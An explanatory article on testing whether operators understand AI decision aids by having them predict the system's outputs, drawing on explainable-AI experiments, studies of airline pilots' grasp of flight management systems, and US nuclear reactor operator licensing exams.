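# Testing whether operators understand an AI system by asking them to predict its outputs

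## What it means to test understanding by prediction

A decision aid is software that gives a person assessments, options or recommendations while the person formally decides. Doctors, judges and lenders use decision aids, and armed forces want more of them. One way to check whether people understand an aid is to ask them to predict what it will do.

Suppose an AI aid ranks courses of action, the military term for alternative plans for the same mission. A brigade has to cross a river, and its staff has drawn up three plans: ford the river to the north at night, seize the bridge in the town, or wait two days for engineers to bring up a bridge. Before anyone sees the aid's ranking, an examiner asks an officer which plan the aid will rank first and what would have to be different for it to rank another first. The officer answers that the aid will rank the town bridge first because it weights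 speed heavily, and that it would switch to the ford if the bridge could not carry tanks. The examiner runs the aid, runs it again with the bridge's load limit set too low for tanks, and compares the results with the officer's answers.

The officer might be the operator, who works with the aid directly, or the commander, who approves or rejects its recommendations, often through a staff and without ever using it. The scene is invented, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, does recommend that people who operate AI decision aids in lethal operations sit exams for an official qualification. Those exams could include prediction questions.

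### Mental models and simulation

The examiner is testing the officer's mental model of the aid, the internal picture a person uses to explain and anticipate what a system does. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define it for AI as "a user's understanding of the AI system". Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, describe it more specifically as a set of connected pieces of knowledge that lets a person simulate the system mentally. The set can be faulty because a piece is missing, a piece does not belong, or the connections are wrong. Their example is a medical AI that classifies patients as diabetic and uses the time of day as an input, since meals affect blood sugar. A doctor who does not know that the AI uses the time of day will mispredict its outputs, however much the doctor knows about diabetes.

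A person's mental model of a system does not have to reproduce its internal workings to predict its behavior. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) point out in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that people predict much of what gravity does without general relativity.

Methods for drawing out this picture are called mental-model elicitation. Hoffman and colleagues list eleven, including thinking aloud, drawing a diagram, finding the faults in an explanation, and predicting results for test cases. They call the prediction task a "quick window" into the mental model and recommend asking for a confidence rating and a written reason with each prediction. They also recommend using more than one method in any study, because the methods can give different results. In one experiment they cite, people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting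 it.

Prediction tests come in two forms. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output for a new input, as the officer did in naming the town bridge. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input and its output and predicts the output for an altered version of the input. For example, after seeing the aid put the bridge first, the officer might predict what it would put first if the bridge could not carry tanks. Both terms come from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They wanted to judge explanations of machine-learning models without a full trial on experts at work, so they treated predicting the model's output as a proxy task, a simplified task that replaces the real decision.

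Their own counterfactual test was harder than the one just described. The person received an input and an output and had to say what change to the input would produce a different output, which is what the examiner asked the officer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead had people predict the output for inputs already edited, since collecting people's own edits does not scale. To say what would flip a ranking, the officer has to search through everything that might affect it. When the examiner supplies the change, the examiner has already done that search, so the test no longer measures whether the officer can do it.

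Simulatability is the degree to which a person can correctly predict a system's outputs. Researchers mostly treat it as a property of the system, averaging over many people's predictions to judge how good a model or an explanation is. A certifying body would instead use it to assess a person, and would have to base its conclusion on that one candidate's answers.

### Stepping through a model and predicting it

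Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had used "simulatability" in a stricter sense. A person must be able to contemplate the entire model at once, taking the input and the model's parameters and working through every calculation in a reasonable time. No type of model is inherently simulatable in this sense. A linear formula with enough terms, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

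Doshi-Velez and Kim require only that the person predict the output correctly, and they wanted a test that would work whether the explanation is the model itself or an after-the-fact account of a black box. Lipton's test requires the person to step through the model's computation. Nobody can do this for a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so everyone fails it. Only the behavioural test is useful for such systems, because users' results on it can still differ.

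Neither property guarantees the other. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment with 1,250 people on a model that estimates apartment prices in New York. One group saw a formula with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another saw a formula with eight inputs. Two more groups saw the two or eight inputs but not the formula, and a fifth had no model. A person can work out the eight-input formula by hand, so it passes Lipton's test. Yet the people who saw it predicted the model's prices worse than any other group, including those who saw the inputs but not the formula. People who saw the two-input formula predicted best.

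Popowski and colleagues provide the opposite case. They showed each of another 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without telling them anything about the algorithm. After some practice with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Two of the algorithms ranked posts by scores that GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, had given them for writing quality or factual presentation, and people predicted both with about 80% accuracy or better. Another algorithm simply counted first-person pronouns. That calculation is easy, but few participants thought of it, and their predictions were close to chance.

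### Three things a person may predict

A tester could ask the officer by the river to predict three things. The first is what the aid will output, such as a ranking that puts the town bridge first. The second is whether that output will be right, meaning whether the bridge is the best of the three plans. The third is what will happen in the world, such as whether the defenders will blow up the bridge before the brigade gets there.

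Forward simulation tests only whether a person can predict the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for that output "regardless of the true output", so a person who exactly predicts a model's mistake gets full marks. Other researchers define a mental model by the ability to predict whether the system will be right. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), for example, defines it as an understanding of the system's strengths, its weaknesses and the boundaries of its errors. Two studies that both claim to measure mental models may therefore be measuring different abilities.

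In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) used an AI that answered questions about pictures by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. Some participants guessed its exact answer, and others guessed only whether that answer would be correct. Without practice, people guessed the exact answer 21% of the time, and after 50 rounds with feedback they reached 51%. People predicting whether the AI would be correct started at 63%, barely above the 58% they would have scored by always saying "correct", and feedback raised this by 13 points. Part of what people learned was the AI's habits, such as usually answering "no" when asked whether it was raining, whatever the picture showed. Someone who has noticed this habit can predict the answer without seeing the picture, but needs to see the picture to know whether the answer is wrong.

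In the apartment study, participants made all three forecasts in a single sitting. For each apartment, they guessed the model's price, saw it, rated how confident they were that the model was right, and then estimated what the apartment had actually sold for. The error in predicting the model is |m − g|, where m is the model's price and g is the person's guess at it. The error in predicting the world is |a − e|, where a is the actual price and e is the person's estimate of it. Neither error determines the other, so a person can predict the model's price to the dollar and still be badly wrong about the actual price.

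Something similar happened with the last apartment in the series, which was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom and did not account for the number of bedrooms, so its price was much too high. Participants who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated price in their own estimates than those who could not. This included the two-input group, which had been the best at predicting the model on ordinary apartments. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth.

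This result is a comparison between groups, and it depends on the procedure. In a third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those shown its formula then corrected its mistakes better than before. In a fourth, a note pointed out the odd layout, and the difference between the groups nearly disappeared. The researchers suspect that the formula gave people so much to look at that they missed the bathrooms. That seems the most likely explanation, and it means that transparency need not always hurt. Even so, the result weakens the case that people who can predict a system will also catch its mistakes.

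The third forecast is hardest when the aid's subject is an enemy. CSET separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people, which lack accurate models and direct observations. It holds that no software can remove the uncertainty in the question "What will the enemy do?" An officer may know exactly how an aid ranks plans without knowing what the defenders intend, and the reverse is also possible.

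A skilled tactician can score well without understanding the aid, though. If the aid picks the best plan in 90 cases out of 100, someone who always recognises the best plan will predict its choice correctly 90 times, even if they have never heard of the aid. Language models that take the test in place of a person can also score well by solving the task themselves, as Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. A fair test needs to control for this, for example by balancing cases that the model gets right with cases that it gets wrong, as Hase and Bansal do.

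### Why prediction appeals, and the doubt about it

Prediction is attractive as a test partly because the answers can be marked against the aid's actual output. The success rate for pure guessing is also known in advance, at one in three for naming the top plan of three and one in six for the whole order. Written explanations are harder to mark consistently. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two people sort 200 short answers into three categories, and the two disagreed on 27 of them before discussion. However, Schrills and Franke noticed that a count of correct predictions does not show which fault in the mental model caused the misses. For example, an instructor who learns only that a candidate got 14 out of 20 still does not know what to teach.

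Asking operators to predict outputs also tests their understanding without relying on their own assessment of it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI agents, 73.0% of survey respondents said they fully understood how their agents behave, while almost half of the people interviewed described partial understanding or none. These were different groups and the study tested neither, so it cannot show who was mistaken, but self-assessments may differ this much depending on how people are asked. People's sense that they can predict a system is also worth studying, and *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) offers a scale for it, but it is not a measure of whether they actually can.

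Baer and colleagues measured both how well people predicted an AI's outputs and how well they thought they understood it. They asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would sort wavy curves into two classes, with a coloured band on each curve meant to mark the part that determined its class. The researchers placed the band correctly for some participants and shifted it for others. When only 70% or 55% of the band covered the right part, participants' predictions were 54% and 53% accurate, respectively, which is close to chance. About 40% of these participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those whose bands were fully correct. Across the whole experiment, no self-rating had a correlation with accuracy above 0.24. Hase and Bansal similarly found that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them predict outputs.

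A prediction test does not require access to the system's internals, so it can be used even when the aid is a neural network or the vendor will not disclose how it works. People may not be able to pass it, however. The feed study is the best evidence that they can do well. The average score was 85% for the five algorithms that met three conditions: the idea behind the ranking came readily to mind, it was a single idea, and people applied it much as the algorithm did. For the other 20 algorithms, the average was 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Ranking posts is close in form to ranking plans, but an aid that trades speed against casualties, fuel and surprise hardly follows a single idea, so its users might well score closer to 54%.

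Some people who pass a prediction test cannot correctly describe the pattern behind the decisions they predicted. Of the 51 participants in Baer and colleagues' experiment who saw fully correct bands, 23 predicted at least 16 of 20 decisions. When asked what pattern the AI used, 12 of these 23 named it, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some of the other 11 may have known the pattern but been unable to put it into words, since a bump in an abstract curve is hard to describe. In the feed study, 8% of participants scored 80% or more while describing a rule that matched the real one weakly or not at all. This was easy in many feeds because posts with many likes tend to have many reposts and views as well, so a person who watches the wrong number still gets most answers right.

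The main doubt about this method is that operators may predict a system's outputs correctly without understanding the system. Philosophers dispute how much understanding requires beyond prediction, but the practical worry is that a commander who has learned patterns in the aid's outputs without learning the reasons for them may keep predicting confidently after the patterns stop holding.

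## Airline pilots and the flight management computer

An airliner's flight management system is the computer that plans the route, tracks the aircraft's position and flies the aircraft through the autopilot and the autothrottle, which moves the levers that set engine thrust. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), a report for NASA, describes three studies of how well pilots of the Boeing 737-300 understood this system. The system is not quite a decision aid, since it carries out instructions and recommends nothing, but the pilot, much like the officer at the river, needs to know what it will do in the situation at hand.

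### Modes, and how they change

Pilots can instruct the system in two ways. They can type in a whole route, with altitudes and speeds along it, and switch on the lateral and vertical navigation modes. The computer then guides the aircraft from one target to the next without further input. Or they can dial in a single target, such as a new heading, and press the button for a mode that steers the aircraft to it. Each mode controls the aircraft differently, and the 737-300 has at least five ways of changing altitude.

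Modes also change without a pilot's command. When a climbing aircraft reaches its target altitude, the system switches from the climb mode to one that holds the altitude. To protect the aircraft, the system also switches modes if a pilot sets a rate of climb so steep that the airspeed leaves its safe range. It goes from vertical speed mode, which holds the rate of climb, to level change mode, which holds the airspeed. The rate of climb can then change sharply although nobody has touched the controls, and the only announcement may be a new label on a display.

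Sarter and Woods define "mode awareness" as the ability to track and anticipate what an automated system does. A lapse in mode awareness often leads to an automation surprise. In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro defines this as a system behaving in ways its operators do not expect, and traces most cases to a poor mental model of the system or poor information about its current state.

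Sarter and Woods discuss one fatal surprise, the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore. A pilot selected a lower altitude, and because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude set earlier, the selection also triggered a mode that put the engines at idle and ignored the programmed altitude limits. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover.

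### What pilots reported, and what they did in training

Earl Wiener had earlier found that about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them. Sarter and Woods sent a similar questionnaire to 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline, and 135 (15%) replied. About two thirds said the automation still surprised them, and 45% said there were modes and features they did not understand. Those percentages may overstate the problem, since pilots who had experiences to report had more reason to answer. The more useful part of the survey asked pilots to describe those experiences.

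Vertical navigation produced the most reports. In 25 of them, pilots said they could not picture the descent path the computer had calculated, so they could not always anticipate how it would keep the aircraft on that path. In another nine, the aircraft did not start down when the pilots expected. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control held them at 29,000 and they did not update the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft flew level past the point where its descent should have begun, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the calculated path.

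Another 54 reports arose because the airline was flying three slightly different versions of the software during the survey, and they did not accept data in the same format. Pilots typed in a new altitude restriction during an approach, often in a hurry, and got the message "Invalid Entry", which did not give the correct format. In some cases the delay contributed to the aircraft breaking its altitude limit. These pilots need not have misunderstood flying or vertical navigation, because the format they had learned was correct for the version on a different aircraft.

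For the second study, Sarter watched ten crews converting to the 737-300 from other aircraft types, over 15 sessions on a ground trainer. After the first three sessions, the crews had little trouble with the basics, and their errors and questions were about how the parts of the system worked together. Some pilots could describe what the autothrottle does during a normal take-off and climb but had difficulty working out what it would do if they had to abandon the take-off. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, the psychologist Robert Glaser's term for knowledge that a person can state but does not use when a situation calls for it.

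At the end of the course, pilots took a four-hour check in a simulator. They had to enter a flight plan, set up a holding pattern, install an approach and do several other tasks with the system. A pilot could pass by following memorised steps, which Sarter and Woods call "recipes", without being able to say why they worked.

### The flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco

The third study was closest to a prediction test. Twenty airline pilots each flew a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 or similar aircraft for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were about to finish their conversion course. An instructor sat in the second seat and played air traffic control. An observer behind them recorded the pilot's actions on a sheet that listed the possible courses of events.

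Sarter and Woods built probes into the flight, based on problems from the first two studies. Some were tasks, such as flying outbound after take-off along a radio bearing with no programmed point on it, which the navigation mode could do only if the pilot created one. Late in the flight, the observer simulated a failure of the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Other probes were questions about events there was no time to simulate. For example, the instructor asked how the pilot would abort the take-off at 40 knots, which labels would appear on the display at the next mode change, or whether a speed just entered for the cruise would carry over to the descent. Most of these questions came during quiet parts of the flight, while the simulation kept running.

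Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with routine jobs such as changing the route. The unusual cases went much worse.

| What the pilot had to do or say | Pilots who fell short |
|---|---|
| Abort a take-off at 40 knots, including disconnecting the autothrottle | 16 of 20 |
| Name both of the important mode labels during the take-off run | 15 of 20 |
| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 15 of 20 |
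| Name all three ways of leaving the approach mode near the runway | 17 of 20 |
| Say how the system holds speed in a "path" descent | 11 of 20 |
| Say how it holds speed in a "speed" descent | 12 of 20 |
| Say where a "path" descent ends | 8 of 20 |
| Say where a "speed" descent ends | 11 of 20 |
| Say what follows if the glideslope fails above 1,500 feet | 46% |
| Say what follows if it fails below 1,500 feet | 85% |

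The last two percentages fit a group of 13 better than a group of 20, so some pilots probably did not face that probe. The figure of 17 for the approach mode also reflects a strict standard, because a pilot needs only one method that works. Seven pilots knew no method. Another seven named at least one that would work and at least one that would not. The order in which they try these methods matters, because a crew told by a controller to turn at once to avoid another aircraft has no time to try one that fails.

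Some probes tested perception more than prediction. When the glideslope signal failed, two indications disappeared from the display in front of the pilot, and some pilots took several minutes to notice.

### Why the aborted take-off caught so many

Below 64 knots, the autothrottle is still driving the engines towards take-off thrust. If the pilot pulls the levers back and lets go, they move forward again, so the pilot has to disconnect the autothrottle as well. Above 64 knots, the autothrottle leaves the levers where the pilot puts them, so pulling them back is enough. Sixteen pilots gave the procedure for speeds above 64 knots.

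Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, points out that pilots usually practise aborted take-offs at high speed, because those are the dangerous ones. The habit they acquire always works in training. The approach mode can mislead pilots in a similar way. During most of the flight, pressing the altitude hold button makes the aircraft hold its altitude. But once the aircraft has locked on to the beams leading to the runway, the button has no effect, because the designers protected the approach mode from accidental changes near the ground.

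Javaux attributes the difficulty to exceptions in the design. An exception requires the pilot to check a condition, remember two procedures and choose between them while doing something else. On this account, the manufacturer is partly responsible for the pilots' errors, and someone who studies the system's logic can predict where the errors will occur. That seems right for the take-off, where one hidden threshold explains most of the wrong answers. Javaux's account also means that questions drawn at random from ordinary flights would hardly ever involve the exceptions, and most of the 20 pilots would have passed such a test.

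### Why Sarter and Woods asked in the cockpit

Sarter and Woods chose not to give their pilots a written test, although it would have been much cheaper. They argued that answering questions out of context is mostly retrieving information, and they wanted to see whether pilots could apply it. The results from the aborted take-off give some support to this argument. When the instructor asked directly whether they would also disconnect the autothrottle, three of the 16 pilots who had left out that step realised their mistake. Those three could describe how the autothrottle worked during take-off, so they would probably have answered a written question about it correctly.

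Only three pilots showed inert knowledge, though. By Sarter and Woods's count, 13 of the 20 did not understand how the autothrottle controls the aircraft during take-off, which a written test would also have revealed. Four pilots disconnected the autothrottle without prompting, but one of them said he did it because he thought it was standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise. An examiner who marked only the action would have given him full credit despite this gap in his understanding.

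Questioning pilots in the cockpit still prompts them. Elsewhere in the same report, Sarter and Woods criticise a method in which the experimenter freezes the simulator, blanks the displays and questions the pilot. They say the question reveals what is relevant, so the answer shows what the pilot can recall when reminded, not what would have come to mind unaided. Their own question about aborting at 40 knots has a milder form of this problem. Mentioning the speed hinted that it mattered, yet most pilots still gave the answer that applies at high speed. They would presumably have done no better in a real emergency, with nobody mentioning 40 knots.

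Another objection is that a pilot who answers a question wrongly might still act correctly in flight. Some pilots said afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who does not expect the levers to move has no reason to hold them.

### Experience and confidence

Pilots with a thousand hours on the system did much better than trainees on only three tasks. All six trainees failed to predict what follows an excessive rate of climb, compared with five of the 14 experienced pilots. Every experienced pilot managed to program an unplanned descent during the cruise, while five of the six trainees could not describe how to do it. The experienced pilots also forgot less often to switch on a mode after entering new targets. Sarter and Woods found no major difference between the groups on the aborted take-off or most of the other hard probes.

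Pilots have little chance to learn these things on regular flights, because the awkward situations are rare and pilots can switch to a simpler mode they know well when one comes up. As a result, a pilot may never discover what they don't know. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said after the simulator flight. Sarter and Woods concluded that pilots were overconfident about the system, because the simulator revealed more problems, and more serious ones, than the survey answers had suggested. The comparison is loose, since the survey and the experiment used different pilots and asked different things, but it is consistent with the weak link between self-ratings and accuracy in Baer and colleagues' experiment.

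### Watching the eyes of 747 pilots

A later study tried to find out where pilots' understanding breaks down, since a surprised pilot may not have looked at the display, or may have looked and not grasped what the label meant. Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois, where Sarter then worked, had 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots make a one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Mumaw, then working on the project at Boeing, said in the talk *What's it doing now* (2000) that half were captains and half first officers, from two US airlines. The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements and actions, and tested their mental models after landing. They also falsified some mode labels during the flight to see whether the pilots would notice.

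In one event, the researchers put the aircraft in a cruise mode that would not start its descent at the planned point. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode before that point. Nine of the other 16 looked at the label for the wrong mode but did nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why it had stayed level.

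So in at least nine of the 16 failures, the pilots had looked at the label. They may not have registered which variant of vertical navigation it named, or they may have registered it without knowing what that variant does. Eye tracking cannot tell which happened. A correct action does not prove that a pilot noticed and understood the variant either, since the pilot who disconnected his autothrottle did so out of habit. Mumaw and Billman call appropriate control actions perhaps the "gold standard" for judging awareness, but they also recommend checking conceptual knowledge, which the 747 study did by asking pilots how each variant behaves.

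### How airlines train pilots now

In 2000, Mumaw argued that conversion courses taught pilots how to use the automation but not why or when to use it. Airlines expected pilots to learn the rest on the job, with no teacher and little feedback from the system. He wanted pilots to have a "simple but complete" mental model that would let them reason about unfamiliar cases.

*Flightpath Management* (2022), a circular from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, advises airlines to train pilots until they can "correctly select, interpret, and anticipate normal autoflight modes" and deal with unexpected ones. It also recommends teaching pilots what each mode does to the aircraft and building the training around realistic scenarios. The circular remains active, but it is advice, and airlines may meet the underlying regulations in other ways. ACT ARC, a committee through which the industry advises the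 FAA on training, had earlier argued that having pilots call out mode changes matters less than having them understand what a mode will do and anticipate the next one.

That training goal requires forward simulation but has no pass mark. It is also limited to "normal" modes, where the pilots Sarter and Woods studied were already fairly good. The FAA covers failures separately and concedes that nobody can train pilots for every malfunction.

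Some airlines are giving pilots more chance to explore the system on the ground, as Sarter and Woods recommended. Halldale's *Cargo Operator Deploys FMS Trainers Across Entire Pilot Workforce* reports that the cargo airline Kalitta Air is supplying trainers for the 747 and 777 systems to its more than 1,000 pilots. It is harder to say whether all this has closed the gaps. When the FAA published a draft of the circular, it acknowledged major improvements over two decades but said there were "still vulnerabilities that need to be addressed", according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *New Guidance for Flight Path Management*. The 16 in 20 pilots who missed the autothrottle were flying a 1980s design with the training of that time, so the figure does not measure the failure rate of pilots now.

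### Rules and learned models

The flight management system follows rules that engineers wrote down, so an instructor could look up and explain the answer to every question in Sarter and Woods's experiment, and could find the exceptions in the logic in advance. A model that learned its behaviour from data has no such written rules. An examiner can run the model on a new case to get the right answer, but has no list of thresholds like the 64 knots to build questions from. The examiner has to find exceptions by trying many cases, and will miss some. After a wrong answer, an instructor may have no reason to give the candidate beyond the model's output.

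Learned models are not necessarily harder to predict. A model's outputs may match intuitions people already have, as GPT-4o's ratings of writing did in the feed study, whereas nobody has an intuition that 64 knots should matter. An aid that usually ranks plans as a good officer would might be easier to predict on ordinary days than an autothrottle, but its exceptions would then be harder for both the officer and the examiner to find.

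Updates also cause more trouble with a learned model. The three software versions at the airline Sarter and Woods studied differed slightly, and someone could have printed the differences on a card for the cockpit. Retraining a model can change its behaviour on many inputs at once, with no list of the changes, which is a reason for a certificate to expire when the software changes.

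## Reactor operators, who must predict to be licensed

Operators of commercial nuclear reactors in the United States need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose exams cover, among other abilities, predicting how the plant will behave. Unlike the similar training goal at airlines, the licence has a pass mark. There is also a published list of what candidates must know, and the NRC can refuse them a licence.

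The NRC issues two main licences, one for reactor operators, who work the controls, and one for senior reactor operators, who direct the crew and mostly leave the controls to others. Candidates for either licence must pass a written exam and an operating test. Senior candidates take the reactor operator's written exam, unless they have already passed it, and an additional written exam.

### From a list of duties to an exam paper

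The exam is based on a list of the knowledge and abilities that operators need to work safely, which the NRC began compiling in the 1980s from existing job and task analyses. The 2007 edition of the NRC's *Knowledge and Abilities Catalog for Nuclear Power Plant Operators* contained about 5,100 statements for pressurised water reactors, the most common type. The current edition (Tindell and Cushing, 2020) drops duplicates, so the total has probably changed. Panels from the NRC and the utilities rate the statements from 1 (insignificant for safe operation) to 5 (essential), and exam writers generally avoid anything rated 2.0 or below.

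Many of the catalogue's statements follow templates that are repeated for each system in the plant. The most relevant template here, as given in the draft of the current edition (Muller, 2017), requires candidates to be able to "predict the impacts" of listed malfunctions on the system and, "based on those predictions, use procedures" to correct them or limit the damage. This is close to counterfactual simulation, because the candidate knows how the plant normally runs and has to work out what one change would do to it. Most statements have a single importance rating, but those that follow this template have separate ratings for operators and senior operators, because examiners can use them to write questions for either licence.

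The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, now in its twelfth revision, explains how to turn the catalogue into an exam. The NRC draws statements from the catalogue at random, with a set number for each part of the job. Of the 75 questions on the operator's paper, six cover reactor theory and thermodynamics, six cover plant-wide matters such as radiation control, and 63 cover plant systems, emergencies and abnormal events. The utility or the NRC then writes a multiple-choice question for each statement. If nobody can write a fair question for a statement, the NRC's chief examiner draws a replacement at random and the writer records the reason. A statement can't be replaced because the training course never covered the topic.

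Utilities may write the exams for their own staff, subject to the NRC's approval, and the random draw keeps them from choosing topics on which their candidates are strong. The draw can also select rare events, because the catalogue lists dozens of malfunctions and emergencies that an operator may never meet at work. The pilots' test would have missed such events if its questions had been based on ordinary flights.

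To pass the written exam, an operator candidate must answer 60 of 75 questions correctly, or 80%. Senior candidates answer 25 more questions and need 80% overall and 70% on those 25. Between 38 and 45 of the operator's questions must test more than recall. The NRC sorts questions into three levels, and its description of the highest includes using knowledge to "predict an event or outcome". But questions that test more than recall can also be about how two systems interact or how to solve a problem. A candidate can miss 15 questions, so someone who predicts poorly but knows the rules and set points well might still pass.

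Memorising old questions can also help, because up to 56 of the 75 questions may come from a bank of those that have appeared on earlier training exams. A candidate who had memorised the entire bank would need only four of the other 19 to pass, which is about what guessing would bring. Nobody is likely to manage that, but the NRC does take leaks seriously. Its *Operator Licensing Program Feedback*, a collection of questions and answers, says that utilities may not give the same simulator scenarios on two consecutive days, even if the candidates promise secrecy. It also answers a question about whether a locked exam room may have removable ceiling tiles, suggesting that it might be wise to lock the papers in a cabinet at night.

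Operators must keep passing tests after they are licensed. Under the long-standing rule in Part 55, the federal regulations on operators' licences, utilities run requalification programmes of no more than 24 months. Each programme includes a comprehensive written exam, and operators take an operating test every year. The written exam is open-book, and the NRC does not accept open-book questions that need only recall.

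### One malfunction, from question to score

The worked example below shows how the prediction and the procedure are used together. Its question is invented, but it follows the catalogue's template and concerns a malfunction the catalogue lists, a failure of pressuriser pressure control.

In a pressurised water reactor, the water that carries heat from the core stays liquid because it is under very high pressure. A tank called the pressuriser maintains that pressure. Electric heaters in the tank boil some of its water to raise the pressure, and a spray of cooler water condenses steam to lower it. At many plants, an automatic controller turns on the heaters or the spray based on the reading from one pressure sensor. Suppose this sensor fails while the reactor is at full power and reads far above the true pressure. The candidate has to say what happens to the true pressure and what the crew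 should do.

| Option | True pressure | Response | Why a candidate might choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Falls | Take manual control, close the spray valves and turn on the heaters | Correct answer |
| B | Falls | Leave the controller in automatic so that it can recover | Knows the effect but expects the controller to notice its own error |
| C | Rises | Take manual control and open the spray valves | Believes the failed sensor |
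| D | Stays the same | Report the faulty sensor and leave the controller in automatic | Assumes the controller compares several sensors, as the system that shuts down the reactor does |

The controller receives a falsely high pressure reading, so it turns off the heaters and opens the spray, and the true pressure drops. If nobody intervenes, the reactor eventually shuts down automatically. Under the plant's procedure for this malfunction, the crew takes over from the controller and then selects a working sensor.

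Option A earns one point and the others earn none, so a candidate who chooses B gets no credit for predicting the pressure correctly. A candidate can also pick A without making a prediction or knowing why it is right, by remembering that this procedure begins with manual control and closed spray valves. The pilots who followed "recipes" passed their simulator check in the same way.

The NRC's rules allow an exam to include a predict-then-act statement without asking the candidate to predict anything. Question writers should try to test both halves of the statement, but if that would take too much work, they may test only the half that requires deeper thinking. The NRC's example of that half is the use of procedures.

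In the simulator, the examiner makes the sensor fail without announcing it. The candidate has to notice that one gauge disagrees with the others, work out which is wrong, and act before the pressure falls too far. Examiners then score the candidate from 0 to 3 on several factors. One is whether the candidate's actions showed an understanding of the system, including its automatic actions and how the candidate's own actions affect the plant. If the candidate's mistakes cause an automatic shutdown that the expected response would have avoided, the examiner records a "significant performance deficiency", which lowers the score.

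The examiner infers the candidate's prediction from the candidate's actions. That inference can be wrong, as it was with the pilot who disconnected his autothrottle out of habit. NRC examiners can ask follow-up questions and record the answers, which helps separate habit from understanding. Pausing the simulator to ask where the pressure is heading would give the candidate a hint, as Sarter and Woods objected.

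### What the scheme depends on, and whether an AI aid could match it

One unusual advantage of the reactor exam is that operators can rely on physics. Spraying cooler water into steam lowers the pressure at every plant, so a candidate can work out the effect of a failure that no instructor ever mentioned. This is why the exam includes thermodynamics. A learned decision aid has no comparable theory behind its outputs. The officer at the river reasonably expects the aid to rank the town bridge lower if the bridge cannot carry tanks, but the aid might have learned to give load limits little weight.

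Plants also have documented designs. The writer of each question must cite a technical reference and explain why the right answer is right and why each wrong answer is plausible but wrong. Mistakes still get through. NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024) describes a question about what a thermocouple, a type of temperature sensor, would show in the control room if its circuit broke. The question came from a national bank and assumed a simplified circuit from a student guide. The site's thermocouples used a more complex circuit and behaved differently, which the exam team learned only from comments after the exam. The pressuriser question could fail in the same way, because D would be right at a plant whose controller compares several sensors.

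An examiner testing operators on a learned aid would not make that mistake, since the aid's output is the right answer. Writing plausible wrong answers would be harder. The NRC advises question writers to start from common misconceptions about a topic, and for a new aid somebody would have to discover these by testing users.

Changes to a plant are slow and documented. The NRC's standards include guidelines for freezing a plant's procedures before an exam, and each question cites the revision number of its source document. An armed force could keep a learned aid similarly fixed by requiring a set version of the model in the contract. It might not want to, because a commander may prefer an aid that learns from last week's fighting to one that stays the same as the version its operators were tested on.

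A decision aid is easier to simulate accurately than a reactor. A reactor simulator is a model of the plant and may not match it. In one exam that the NRC audited, candidates would have failed a task only if the plant's water and steam had become unstable, and the reviewer doubted that the simulator could reproduce such instability. A copy of the aid's software, however, behaves just as the aid in the field does, given the same inputs. But an exercise can supply tidy reports about the enemy, and the aid may rank plans differently when the reports are late, contradictory or false.

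The last condition is an agreed right answer, which the reactor exam needs for both the prediction and the action. Examiners can check a prediction about an aid against the aid's output. They can check a reactor operator's action against procedures that engineers wrote and reviewed in advance, but commanders have no procedure for deciding when to reject the aid's first choice. Two good officers could predict the same ranking and disagree about whether to follow it.

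Even the NRC has to set some pass-fail limits by convention. The simulator test includes critical tasks, actions essential to controlling an emergency, and examiners need a limit beyond which the candidate has failed. In three of the 14 operating tests it audited, the NRC found time limits with no obvious basis, and in two cases the only justification on file was "agreement by management". In another test, candidates could reach the point of failure only after completing the task, so nobody could fail it. If exam writers make these mistakes with documented plants and written procedures, they will probably make more when testing a commander's judgment.

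### Exams for reactors that nobody has run

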